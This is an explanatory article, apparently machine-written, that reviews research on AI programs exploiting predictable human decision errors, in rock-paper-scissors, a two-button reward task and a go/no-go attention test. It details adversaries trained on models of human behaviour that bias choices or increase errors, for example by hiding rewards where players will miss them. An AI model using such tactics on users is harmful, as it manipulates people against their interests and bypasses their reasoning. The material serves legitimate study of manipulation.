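# How AI systems exploit human cognitive limits: controlled measurements and what carries over to other domains

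## What exploiting a cognitive limit means and how it is measured

People make errors in their decisions because their attention, memory, time and ability to calculate are limited. Some of these errors are regular enough for a computer program to predict. A program whose score depends on a person's choices can raise that score by choosing actions that exploit the errors it predicts. Researchers have built such programs and measured their gains in games, chat conversations and laboratory choice tasks.

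A cognitive limit is any bound on human attention, memory, time or computation that causes errors. Exploiting one means acting on a prediction of how a person will err to get an outcome that the same action would not have produced with someone who did not err that way.

### Bounded rationality and the kinds of error

The theory behind these terms dates from the 1950s. Economists then modelled people as knowing every option, ranking every outcome and calculating which option led to the best one. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), found no evidence that anyone performs these calculations in a choice of any complexity. He asked what rational behaviour would look like for a creature with the information and computing capacity that people really have, and proposed that it would stop searching once it found an acceptable option. In his example, someone selling a house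 sets an acceptable price of $15,000 and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this satisficing. The wider theory is called bounded rationality, a name that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces to his 1957 book.

Simon tried the method on chess. From a middle-game position, the next sixteen moves (eight a side) can be played in about 10^24 legal ways. By looking only for clearly won positions, he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100. But an opponent who knew which lines people leave out could steer the game towards them.

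The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* treats memory, visual perception and attention as limits separate from computation. Whichever limit causes them, errors take different forms, and their form determines whether anyone can exploit them.

*BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) defines a cognitive bias as a systematic deviation from rationality. It reports that psychologists have identified roughly 200 such biases since the 1950s, and that no theory of their origins is widely accepted. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein) uses a shooting range to distinguish bias from noise. One team's shots cluster tightly away from the bull's-eye, so an onlooker can predict roughly where the next will land. Another team's shots scatter all around the bull's-eye, so earlier shots are of very little help in predicting the next. In Evan Nesterak's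 interview *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman explains that mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, which means equal amounts of either reduce accuracy equally. But bias is far more useful to an exploiter, because only bias makes the next error predictable.

But what counts as noise depends on how much the observer knows. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of US asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. The result looks random to an applicant who doesn't know which judge will hear the case, but a lawyer who does know can predict it fairly well. Variation across a group can hide consistent habits in each person, and a program with enough records of one person may find them.

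People make a different kind of error when they run out of time or capacity. An opponent may not be able to predict which mistake a person will make, but it can make mistakes more frequent by shortening the time available or posing a problem too big to hold in mind. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) reports on 218 people who each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of seven programs. The programs' patterns were more complex when a player had to track more past events. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (2026), Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues used a larger set of games from the same source, with 411 people and 15 programs, and had several language models play the same programs. The strongest models won more often than people did, and against more complex patterns, so there is a range of patterns that a machine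 can follow but its human opponent cannot. Engines that play odds chess, in which one side starts with one or more pieces missing, appear to work in a similar range when they avoid exchanges and choose unfamiliar positions.

### Strength, persuasion and manipulation

A program can beat people without exploiting them. A calculator is better than a person at long division, but it would give the same answers against a rival who made no mistakes. The line is harder to draw in chess, where an engine that always plays the objectively best move still benefits from its opponent's blunders, even though it doesn't choose its moves by predicting them. A useful test is whether the program would have played differently against someone with different weaknesses.

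Persuading someone with good arguments is not exploitation either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes rational persuasion as influence through facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which leaves the other person free to think the matter over. A chatbot that changes someone's mind this way does not rely on an error in their reasoning, so it would have persuaded a more careful reasoner too.

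Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, either by exploiting heuristics or biases or by misrepresenting information. Only the first method involves a cognitive limit in the sense used here, since a well-made lie can mislead even someone who reasons flawlessly. Exploitation can also occur without manipulation. A rock-paper-scissors player who throws paper because the opponent favours rock exploits a habit without bypassing the opponent's reasoning, since the opponent knows this is a contest and may do the same. Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging separately, as a change in how options are laid out, and it may or may not exploit a cognitive limit. A pension scheme that enrols people by default because most of them never change a default exploits a predictable habit, even if it leaves them better off.

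Exploitation also differs from attempted manipulation because, by definition, it has already gained something, whereas an attempt can fail. The DeepMind team therefore counts how often a model tries to manipulate people (propensity) separately from how far their beliefs or actions change (efficacy).

### Rock-paper-scissors in numbers

Score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and take an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The three possible throws then earn, on average per round:

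- paper: ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.25
- rock: ½ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 = 0
- scissors: ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = −0.25

Always playing paper is the best response, meaning the strategy that scores most against this particular opponent. An equilibrium strategy is one that no opponent can beat on average, and a player chooses it without regard to the opponent's weaknesses. In this game, it means choosing rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability. It averages 0 points a round against everyone, including this opponent. The gain from exploitation is the difference between the two strategies' average scores, which is 0.25 points a round, or 75 points over 300 rounds.

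A player who exploits an opponent also becomes exploitable, which Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* presents as a paradox. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who notices that the player keeps choosing paper can switch to scissors and win every round.

| Strategy | Against the rock-heavy opponent | Against one who has noticed and plays scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, a third each | 0 | 0 |
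| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |
| Deliberate paper in one round out of five, equilibrium in the rest | +0.05 | −0.2 |

The cautious mixture in the last row reduces the gain and the danger by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at four to one. If an exploiter who always plays paper takes ten rounds to notice that the opponent has switched, it loses everything it gained in the previous forty. The exploiter can then move to rock, and the opponent to paper. Economists model this back-and-forth as level-k thinking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a level-0 player follows a simple habit, a level-1 player makes the best response to that habit, a level-2 player makes the best response to level 1, and everyone stops after some finite number of steps.

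### Whether people have such habits, and whether they can drop them

Real players are less lopsided than the imaginary one. Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues (2016), in *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, had 31 people play 225 rounds against a computer that played the equilibrium strategy. They threw rock 35.6% of the time, which was not significantly more than chance. The order of their throws was more predictable. After a loss, they tended to switch to the item their last throw would have beaten, and after a draw, to the item that would have beaten their last throw. Psychologists call the basic habit win-stay, lose-shift, meaning that people repeat a choice that won and abandon one that lost. Forder and Dyson (2016), in *Behavioural and neural modulation of win-stay but not lose-shift strategies*, varied the value of winning and losing. This changed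 how often people stayed after a win but hardly affected how often they shifted after a loss, so shifting after a loss may be harder to control.

Such habits do no harm against an opponent who plays at random, since every way of playing then averages 0, but they lose rounds against an opponent who exploits them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, built a program to do this. It used several Markov chains, each a table of how often the player had followed a given run of recent moves with rock, paper or scissors. The tables differed in how many moves back they reached. Before every round, the program picked the chain that had scored best over the last five or ten rounds. Fifty-two people played 300 rounds each, for money, and the program beat more than 95% of them. In one group of 11, it finished about 36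 wins ahead on average, or 0.12 a round, where equilibrium play would have averaged 0. One player won 47 rounds and lost 198. The best chain varied greatly from player to player, so the program won more by exploiting individual habits than by exploiting habits common to people in general.

Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025) measured a smaller margin in *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*. They analysed 298 people who played 300 rounds against a program that adjusted itself after every round. The players ended 15.4 wins behind on average, about 0.05 a round, with a wide spread. The analysis excluded anyone who took less than 600 milliseconds a round. Those players did noticeably worse, which might be an effect of haste, though the team attributed it to lack of engagement. The main finding was that players seem to defend themselves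 by imitating randomness, switching from one simple rule to another. Right after a switch, results swung in their favour because the program had learned a rule that no longer applied. The method for detecting switches produces many false positives, so their exact timing is uncertain.

The habits also appear when people play each other. Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Neural decoding of competitive decision-making in Rock–Paper–Scissors*, recorded 31 pairs of players over 480 games. A Markov chain predicted most players' throws better than chance.

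*Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (Sundvall and Dyson, 2022) tested whether people can abandon win-stay, lose-shift (repeating a move after a win and changing it after a loss) when doing so helps them win. In each of two experiments, 40 people played against one opponent that moved at random and another that followed a fixed rule in 70% of rounds. Beating the rule sometimes required changing moves after a win or repeating a move after a loss. Players won 49% and 47% of rounds against the rule-follower in the two experiments, compared with about a third against the random opponent, and they did no worse when the winning move went against win-stay, lose-shift. Against the random opponent, the groups showed no overall win-stay, lose-shift pattern, although many individuals leaned toward or away from it.

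This is good evidence that people can adapt but do so incompletely. Someone who had worked out the rule would have won about 80% of rounds, but 8 of the 40 players in one experiment and 10 in the other never did significantly better than chance. The opponent may also matter. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026), a study of only nine people, found that a few sequences from games between humans were more complex than any from games against a random-number generator.

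### How researchers measure the effect

The cleanest available measure is how much more a best response earns than an equilibrium strategy (0.25 in the worked example, 0.12 in the group of 11), because equilibrium play in such a game earns 0 against any opponent. But few tasks outside small games have an equilibrium that anyone can compute.

Researchers can measure loss when they have an answer key. An answer key is an independent standard, such as a chess engine or a known correct answer, that shows whether a choice was an error and often how large the loss was. No single throw in rock-paper-scissors is right or wrong, but Dyson and colleagues use the equilibrium frequencies as a standard for a long run of throws. Without a key, researchers are like an onlooker behind the target at the shooting range, who cannot see the bull's-eye. The onlooker can measure scatter and predict where a tight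 cluster will receive its next shot, but cannot tell an accurate team from a biased one. Similarly, a human model, meaning a program fitted to records of behaviour that predicts what a person will do next, may predict choices well in a domain where nobody can show that they were mistakes.

The answer key can itself be disputed, because thinking takes effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To follow decision theory strictly, he must compute the digit even if the work costs more than the prize. Guessing would therefore count as an error, though it is sensible by most other standards.

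Measuring change against a baseline requires no answer key. The baseline is how people behave in the same task without the system's influence. If 50 people in 100 choose an option unaided, and 62 in 100 choose it after talking to a chatbot, the effect is 12 percentage points. To make the comparison fair, experimenters assign people to the two groups at random, so that age, skill and prior opinion differ between the groups only by chance. A shift of this kind proves that the system influenced people, but not that it exploited a cognitive limit, because a good argument could produce the same shift.

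All these measures describe the setting in which they were taken. When Wang and colleagues compared people with language models, they fitted each behaviour model to half of the data and scored it on the other half, which guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples. But both halves came from the same experiment, with the same rules and opponents. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was fitted on and those it is used in, and a model that predicted well before the shift may predict poorly after it. Transfer is the degree to which a method or effect found in one task, population or domain holds in another.

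Transfer can fail even within one game. Dyson's earlier experiments found clear lose-shift habits against random opponents, but the later experiments with Sundvall found none at group level. Sundvall and Dyson suggest this may be because their players also faced a beatable opponent in other blocks, but they had not tested the idea.

### Questions to put to each case

How far a result is likely to carry depends on conditions that one can check case by case.

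- What data on human behaviour did the system have? The 2020 rock-paper-scissors program needed none in advance, because it built its tables from the moves of the player in front of it. A system that meets each person only once has to rely on records of other people.
- Did it get quick feedback? In rock-paper-scissors every round shows within seconds whether a prediction was right. The result of advice about a career or a pension may take decades to arrive.
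- Did an answer key exist? Without one, researchers can count changed choices but cannot say which of them were errors.
- Could the people adapt? Players who saw the score after every round changed their rules and won back some ground. Someone who never learns that he made a mistake has no reason to change anything.

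## Biasing a choice between two equally rewarded options

Entrants in the Choice Engineering Competition tried to make people press one of two buttons more often than the other, even though both buttons carried the same number of rewards. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced it as a contest between two approaches. Choice architects rely on qualitative principles of psychology, such as the principle that first impressions last. Choice engineers use a mathematical model of how people choose to compute the sequence of rewards that should sway them most. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Two papers on the results appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025, and they give different impressions of which approach won.

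### The task and its baseline

Each player made 100 choices between two buttons. For each choice, a reward schedule determined in advance whether each button would give a reward. It could assign a reward to both buttons, one or neither, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each button over the whole session. Players saw only whether the button they pressed gave a reward. They earned one cent per reward, on top of a fixed fee of 40 cents, and tried to collect as many rewards as they could. They didn't know about the 25-reward rule, or that the designer wanted them to prefer one of the buttons, the target.

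The rule stops a designer from simply putting every reward on the target. Someone who presses only one button collects 25 rewards, whichever button it is. Someone who presses at random also collects 25 on average, because each button gives a reward on a quarter of the trials. The totals therefore give nobody a reason to prefer either button. Every schedule also has a mirror image that favours the other button by the same amount, so the baseline for randomly drawn schedules should be 50% of presses on the target, on average.

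The two buttons offer the same total reward, but at some moments one is better than the other. A player who knew the schedule could collect up to 50 rewards by switching at the right times.

According to the Choice Engineering Competition's website, the organisers chose 25 rewards because simulations suggested that about that many would give a schedule built on the right model of human choice the best chance of winning.

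There were two tracks. In the static track, an entry was a pair of lists marking the 25 trials on which each button would give a reward. The lists were fixed before the session and were the same for every player. In the dynamic track, an entry was a computer program. Before each trial, it received the record of all earlier rewards and presses and chose which buttons would give a reward if pressed. The program could adapt to each player, but it could not change the rewards for a trial once the player had pressed a button.

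Entrants also had data from 500 people, according to the Choice Engineering Competition's *Model Calibration (prior to the competition)*. Of these, 400 had each played one of 20 random schedules that obeyed the rule, with 20 people per schedule. The other 100 had played a version with 33 rewards on one button and 17 on the other.

### Intuition against Q-learning

Dan and Loewenstein's example of an intuitive design uses the primacy effect, the tendency of early experience to have a strong influence. It puts all 25 of the target button's rewards on the first 25 trials and all 25 of the other button's rewards on the last 25. Players should come to prefer the target early and find out too late that the other button gives rewards.

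How well this works depends on how people learn. Q-learning, a standard model, assumes that a player keeps a running estimate of what each button is worth and mostly presses the one with the higher estimate. After each press, only the estimate for the pressed button changes:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The reward is 1 or 0, and α, the learning rate, sets how far a single result moves the estimate. A second formula turns the two estimates into a probability. In a common version, the chance of pressing the target is 1 / (1 + e^(−β × d)), where d is the target's estimate minus the other button's and β sets how strictly the player follows the higher one. Suppose that α is 0.2, β is 5 and both estimates start at 0. Five trials might then go like this:

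| Trial | Button pressed | Reward | Estimate for target | Estimate for other button | Chance of target next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | target | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 73% |
| 2 | target | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 69% |
| 3 | other | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 69% |
| 4 | target | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 84% |
| 5 | other | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 65% |

The reward on trial 5 lowered the player's preference for the target by 19 points. If the schedule had put the other button's reward on trial 4 instead, the player would have pressed the target and never seen that reward, but it would still have counted towards the 25. The designer can't know which button the player will press next, but can use the model to estimate the odds. When the chance of a target press is 84%, a reward on the other button has only a 16% chance of being found.

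The formula also shows a weakness in the primacy schedule. Twenty-five early rewards can push the target's estimate close to 1, but each unrewarded press then cuts it by a fifth, so ten such presses bring it down to about 0.11 with about 65 trials left. Spreading the target's rewards out would keep the estimate up for longer.

The rule allows about 6 × 10^46 static schedules, far too many to try on people. An engineer can instead search among them by computer, scoring each candidate on a simulated player. Dan and Loewenstein did this with a Q-learning player, which chose the target 55% of the time under the primacy schedule and 64% under a schedule optimised for Q-learning. They also trained a neural network to set the rewards dynamically, which raised the figure to 70%. All three percentages are for a simulated player, not people. Other researchers have tested a neural-network adversary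 against people in the same task.

In the same simulations, schedules optimised for a different theory of choice, CATIE, moved the Q-learning player to only 53% in the static version and 52% in the dynamic one, which is worse than the simple intuitive design. Because an optimised schedule's success depends on how well its model describes the player, a contest on real people also tests which model is closest to how they choose.

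### CATIE and the search for patterns

CATIE stands for contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration. Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev of the Technion designed the model to combine several tendencies. Trend means following a recent rise or fall in payoffs, inertia means repeating the last choice, and exploration means trying a button to see what it does.

The contingent average is the part that differs most from Q-learning. A player who uses it averages only the past presses that came after a run of outcomes matching the latest run. *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* found that across many kinds of changing two-way choices, this works better than relying on the most recent results.

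If a button pays on every third press, a contingent-average player expects a reward after two misses in a row, because one has always followed. A Q-learning player with a learning rate of 0.2 settles into a cycle in which its estimate is lowest, about 0.26, just before the reward, and highest, about 0.41, just after it, when the next press is certain to miss. The two models' reward estimates therefore peak at opposite points in the cycle, and a designer who relies on the wrong model will assign rewards to the other button at the wrong time.

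Evidence suggests that people depart from Q-learning in this direction. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017) analysed many learning experiments and found that after a rare success from a risky option, people are relatively likely to choose it again on the next trial, least likely on the trial after that, and then increasingly likely for about 15 trials. The paper attributes such effects to people's combined tendencies to look for patterns, change course after a surprise, and avoid an option after a bad experience, so that they never learn it has improved (the "hot stove effect"). *On Surprise, Change, and the Effect of Recent Outcomes* (Nevo and Erev, 2012) likewise found that a surprisingly good payoff can make people less likely to repeat the choice that produced it, contrary to both Q-learning and the win-stay habit seen in rock-paper-scissors.

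### RaCaS: a pattern as bait

The highest-scoring dynamic entry was RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), by Haran Shani-Narkiss and Oren Amsalem, who were doctoral students in computational neuroscience when they saw the announcement. *Behind RaCaS*, the team's own account, traces the idea to informal tests of their static schedules. Colleagues who clicked through the schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic. The pair guessed that people enjoy being able to predict rewards, apart from the rewards themselves, and built the program around that guess.

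*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes how the program works. For the first 11 trials, every second press of the target is rewarded. The interval then lengthens to every third press up to trial 25, every fourth up to trial 40 and every fifth up to trial 60, and shortens again towards the end. The incentive to keep pressing the target is that the player can learn each rhythm, notice when it changes and work out the new one. To discourage presses of the other button, the program stops the sequence when one occurs and resumes it only once the player has gone back to the target for a while. If ten presses in a row go unrewarded, the program switches to an easier pattern.

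RaCaS still had to give the other button its 25 rewards. It put many of them on trials when the target was also due to give a reward, because a player who had learned the pattern would be pressing the target. It held the rest back until the final trials. Players who rarely tried the other button gave the program more chances to do this, so when they did try it, they often got no reward and had even less reason to return.

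### The results

The 262 people who played against RaCaS pressed the target 69.8% of the time. Two almost identical versions of RaCaS scored 70.4% and 69.2%, so the result does not depend on one lucky sample. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect size of 1.16 (Cohen's d, here the distance from 50% divided by the standard deviation across players). That implies a standard deviation of about 17 points and a 95% margin of error of about 2 points for the combined figure and 3 for each version.

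They also compared both versions with the entry labelled as the first static schedule, apparently the static winner. One version led it by 3 to 8 points and the other by 2 to 7 (95% confidence intervals), which puts the static entry near 65%. Judging from their test statistics, about 600 people played it, so its margin of error is about one point. It had that many players because the organisers used successive rejects, which drops weak entries along the way and assigns more players to the strong ones.

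Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the organisers' press release, reports that a schedule based on CATIE was the most effective and did significantly better than those based on Q-learning or intuition alone. But the RaCaS team had also entered intuitive static schedules, and *Behind RaCaS* reports roughly 64% for the best of them, not significantly different from the static winner. This intuitive schedule concentrated the target's rewards early and delayed many of the other button's. It also placed rewards on the other button when the player had probably just won on the target, on the theory that people seldom switch right after a win.

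| Entry | Track | Basis | Target presses | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaCaS, version 1 | dynamic | hunch about patterns | 70.4% | about ±3 points |
| RaCaS, version 2 | dynamic | hunch about patterns | 69.2% | about ±3 points |
| Static winner | static | CATIE | about 65% | about ±1 point |
| RaCaS team's best static entry | static | intuition | about 64% | no significant difference from the static winner |
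| Q-learning schedules | static | Q-learning | significantly below CATIE | |

The margins of error and the static winner's score are calculations from the published test statistics, so they are approximate.

### Did the models win?

Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that choice engineering was the most successful way of shaping behaviour in their task. This is defensible for the static track but wrong across both tracks, because RaCaS, whose designers had no quantitative model, scored about five points more than the best static entry. Dan and Loewenstein had said from the start that they would judge the tracks separately, and the press release describes only the contest among schedules, which CATIE won. Plonsky helped to design CATIE and is an author of the results paper, but the rules had offered winners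 co-authorship in advance.

Even on the static track, the CATIE schedule's margin over the best intuitive entry was small. If each schedule had 600 players, a one-point gap would still not reach the usual threshold for significance, though CATIE may have been slightly better. The organisers' statement that it beat intuition could be true of the intuitive entries as a group but not of the strongest one. CATIE clearly beat Q-learning, but the evidence that it beat a good intuitive schedule is much weaker.

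RaCaS's lead is harder to interpret because, unlike the static entries, it could adapt to each player's choices. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, moving from a static to a dynamic schedule raised the bias from 64% to 70% when both used the same Q-learning model. RaCaS's lead over the static winner is about the same size, so adaptation alone might account for all of it. If so, the result is little help in comparing hunches with models. RaCaS also beat every other dynamic entry, which shows that adapting is not enough without a good idea of what to adapt towards. The fairest test would compare RaCaS with a dynamic schedule optimised for CATIE, with similar numbers of players on each.

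The two approaches are also more similar than their labels suggest. CATIE models people as looking for patterns in the order of outcomes, and RaCaS supplies a pattern for them to find. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that models based only on learning from reward cannot account for some of their findings. This criticism is fair for Q-learning, whose estimates ignore rhythm, but weaker for CATIE. Running RaCaS on a simulated CATIE player would show whether the model predicts something close to 70%. In *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) suggest that the linear update used in standard models may also oversimplify how people learn from rewards.

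A liking for patterns may not explain RaCaS's success. Its players found about three times as many rewards on the target as on the other button. Adjusted for how often they pressed each, they received roughly 27 rewards per 100 presses of the target and 21 per 100 of the other, so someone with no interest in patterns would also have drifted towards the target. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of predictability from the effects of a sense of control, direct reinforcement or dislike of risk. An experimenter could test the pattern explanation by giving a second group the same number of rewards on each side in scrambled order.

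It is also debatable how far RaCaS exploited a cognitive limit in the strict sense. Part of the players' error came from missing information, because they saw only the outcome of the button they pressed. Even someone with perfect memory and unlimited time could have underestimated the other button. The rest of the error came from players' reluctance to keep checking a button that had disappointed them, which the program relied on when it saved rewards for the end.

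### How far the result reaches

The bonus was only 25 cents, and people might take more care with a pension, although higher pay does not reliably remove errors of this kind. *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2022) reports a different repeated-choice experiment in which people tried out alternatives too often, and neither higher stakes nor practice rounds made a significant difference. This is only indirect evidence, because RaCaS encouraged the opposite mistake.

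The players were anonymous online workers, and the organisers did not record their age or sex. Some may not have been paying attention. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* describes random button-pressing as not uncommon in such experiments, especially when good performance is not rewarded. Random pressing would have pulled the average towards 50%, so the average for attentive players may have been higher than 69.8%. Some people also press one button throughout, but Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found that excluding players who chose one side more than 95% of the time did not significantly change their main results.

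These results come from a single task in which the designer controlled every reward for 100 trials and the player had no other source of information. Few real settings give anyone that much control. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges that found an average effect of 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. RaCaS scored 1.16 on the same scale. The team regards 69.8% as a lower bound because several of its design choices were arbitrary and further tuning could improve them. That may be true of the two-button task, but the figure doesn't establish a lower bound for any other setting.

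The competition also measured influence rather than harm. RaCaS's players collected about 25.4 rewards on average, which is not statistically different from what random pressing would earn. Those who divided their presses fairly evenly collected 28 rewards, against 24.6 for the rest, who missed a chance to earn about three cents more.

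## An adversary trained on a model of human behaviour

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) fitted a neural network to records of how people play the two-button task, trained a second program to manipulate that network, and then tested the second program on new people. Those people pressed the target button 70% of the time. RaCaS, published nearly five years later, reached 69.8%, but its design began with a guess about what people like, which the earlier method did not use.

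The team calls the second program an adversary, although its goal can be friendly. They tested the method on the two-button task, a test of attention and a game about trusting someone with money.

### Fitting the human model

The human model is a recurrent neural network, a program that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a short list of numbers from each step to the next. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) had argued for using such networks in place of standard models of choice, which assume in advance how a person learns and may therefore miss much of what people do. Q-learning, for example, always updates its estimate for the pressed button by the same formula, whereas a recurrent network learns its updating rule from the data.

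On each trial, the network receives the player's last choice, the reward it earned and whatever is now on the screen. It combines these with its list of numbers, called the internal state, to produce a new state, and turns that into a probability for each action the player could take next. Fitting the network means adjusting its weights, Θ, to make this loss as small as possible:

L(Θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log πₙₜ(aₙₜ)

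Here aₙₜ is the action that person n took on trial t, and πₙₜ(aₙₜ) is the probability the network had assigned to that action. If the network assigned 80% to the button the person then pressed, the trial adds 0.22 to the loss. A probability of 50% adds 0.69, and 10% adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

Dezfouli and colleagues used tiny networks. They tried internal states of 3, 5, 8 and 10 numbers and kept the size that best predicted data left out of the fitting. The best size was 10 for people in the two-button task, 8 for the attention test and 3 for the trust game, according to their *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

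### Training the adversary and putting it in front of people

The team then froze the network's weights and used the network as a stand-in for a person. They trained the adversary on it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually shifts towards those that bring a higher total score. In the two-button task, the adversary chose before each trial whether to place a reward on both buttons, on neither, on the target alone or on the other button alone. It scored a point whenever the simulated player pressed the target. Because a reward can change choices many trials later, the adversary had to learn the value of whole sequences of placements.

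Dezfouli and colleagues judged it unfeasible to train the adversary on people, because people respond slowly and the training needs a great many samples. They compared 18 versions of the two-button adversary at nine stages of training and ran 2,000 simulated games for each comparison, a total of 324,000 games, not counting the training itself. At the rates they paid online workers, about 65 cents a game, running these checks alone with people would have cost over $200,000. They instead fitted the human model to the records of 484 people from an earlier experiment by Dan and Loewenstein.

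In the final step, a real person replaces the simulated one. The human model no longer makes choices, but it still updates its internal state after each of the person's choices, and the adversary uses that state to select its next action. Because the state summarises the player's choices so far, the adversary can treat a player who keeps alternating between buttons differently from one who has settled on a single button.

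An adversary that works this way is closed-loop, because the person's responses feed back into its decisions. Dezfouli and colleagues also built an open-loop adversary for the attention test. Its only inputs were the trial number and how many signals of each kind it had already used. It could therefore exploit tendencies that many people share, but not the habits of an individual participant.

### Two buttons: 70% with people, 76.4% in simulation

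The team first tried the method on simulated players whose learning algorithm they knew. They generated records from 1,000 Q-learning players, fitted a network to the records and trained an adversary against the network. The network chose the adversary's target option 73.8% of the time, and the actual Q-learning algorithm did so 73.4% of the time. Dan and Loewenstein's neural-network adversary had reached 70% against the same kind of player, but they had used the Q-learning formula to train it, whereas the team used only records of the players' behaviour.

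In the human experiment, the researchers fitted the network to the 484 existing records and tested the adversary on 157 new players from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The 70% average was far above the 50% expected without influence (p < 0.001). Against the model of human behaviour, the same adversary got 76.4%.

In simulated games, the adversary usually opened with a run of rewards on the target. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary placed rewards on the other button, where the player was unlikely to find them. Dezfouli and colleagues call this burning the rewards, since each one counted towards the compulsory 25 without affecting the player. Meanwhile, the adversary rewarded the target only occasionally, which kept the player there and saved rewards for later. If the player started choosing the other button, the adversary gave a short burst of rewards on the target.

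One simulated player tended to alternate between the two buttons. After trying the other button and finding nothing, it usually went back to the target on the next trial. The adversary put the other button's reward on that next trial, so the player kept missing it by one press.

The adversary for Q-learning players instead gave the target a few rewards in the first half and the other button none, which was enough to keep the chance of a target press at around 70 to 80%. Towards the end, it used up the other button's rewards and gave the target more rewards to offset their effect.

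### The same task with a different learner

To see how specialised these tactics were, Dezfouli and colleagues swapped the opponents. The swapped games, like the others in this table, were simulations.

| Adversary trained against | Target choices by the Q-learning model | Target choices by the human model |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning players | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Against the human model, the adversary trained on Q-learning scored 8.1 points above the 50% baseline, less than a third of the 26.4 points scored by the adversary trained on the human model. Against Q-learning, the adversary trained on the human model scored 5.2 points above the baseline, less than a quarter of the 23.8 points scored by the adversary trained on Q-learning. The buttons, number of trials and reward budget were the same in every case, and only the way the player learned differed.

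This is the study's most direct evidence on transfer. It suggests that an adversary's skill depends on how well its tactics fit one kind of learner, and that knowing the task well helps little without a good model of human behaviour. Dan and Loewenstein's simulations had suggested the same. The figures also show that the adversary was exploiting its opponent in the strict sense, because a program that was merely good at the task would have done about as well against either learner.

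But the study didn't test the Q-learning adversary on real people, so 58.1% is the human model's prediction. That model overestimated its own adversary's success by 6.4 points, and it could also be wrong about the Q-learning adversary. The Choice Engineering Competition gives the prediction some support, because Q-learning schedules swayed real players significantly less than the CATIE schedule did.

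### Go or no-go: more errors from the same signals

Unlike the two-button task, the attention test has correct answers. In each of 350 trials, people see either a "go" signal, such as an orange circle, or a "no-go" signal, such as a blue triangle. They should press the space bar for a go signal and do nothing for a no-go signal. Go signals make up 90% of trials, so pressing becomes a habit that people must suppress on the 35 or so no-go trials.

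The adversary could choose only when no-go signals came. It could not add more or make them harder to see. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the human model to data from 770 people who had seen the signals in random order, trained the open-loop adversary against that model and tested it on 139 other people. People made an average of 11.7 errors with the adversary's ordering, about 23% more than the 9.5 with a random ordering (p < 0.001).

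In the records, people made more errors on no-go signals late in the session. The trained adversary spread these signals over the whole session but made them somewhat more frequent towards the end. Putting them all at the end would probably have made people more cautious. Because many people tire in the same way, the adversary could exploit this pattern without monitoring individuals.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Dezfouli and colleagues recruited the adversary's group after the random-order group instead of assigning people to the two conditions at random, so part of the difference could come from who took part. They also excluded anyone in either group who made 32 or more errors. If the adversary caused some people to make that many errors, excluding them hid part of its effect. The two problems could bias the result in opposite directions, and the published figures do not show which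 bias is larger.

### The trust game: one method, two aims

In the third task, an investor and a trustee play ten rounds. In each round, the investor receives 20 units of money and can pass any part of it to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount passed on, and the trustee decides how much of the tripled sum to return. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

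Suppose that the investor passes on 10 units and keeps 10. The trustee receives 30. If it returns a third, the investor ends the round with 10 + 10 = 20 and the trustee with 30 − 10 = 20. If it returns nothing, the investor has 10 and the trustee 30. In general, an investment of I leaves both sides equal when the trustee returns a share of 2/3 − 10/(3I):

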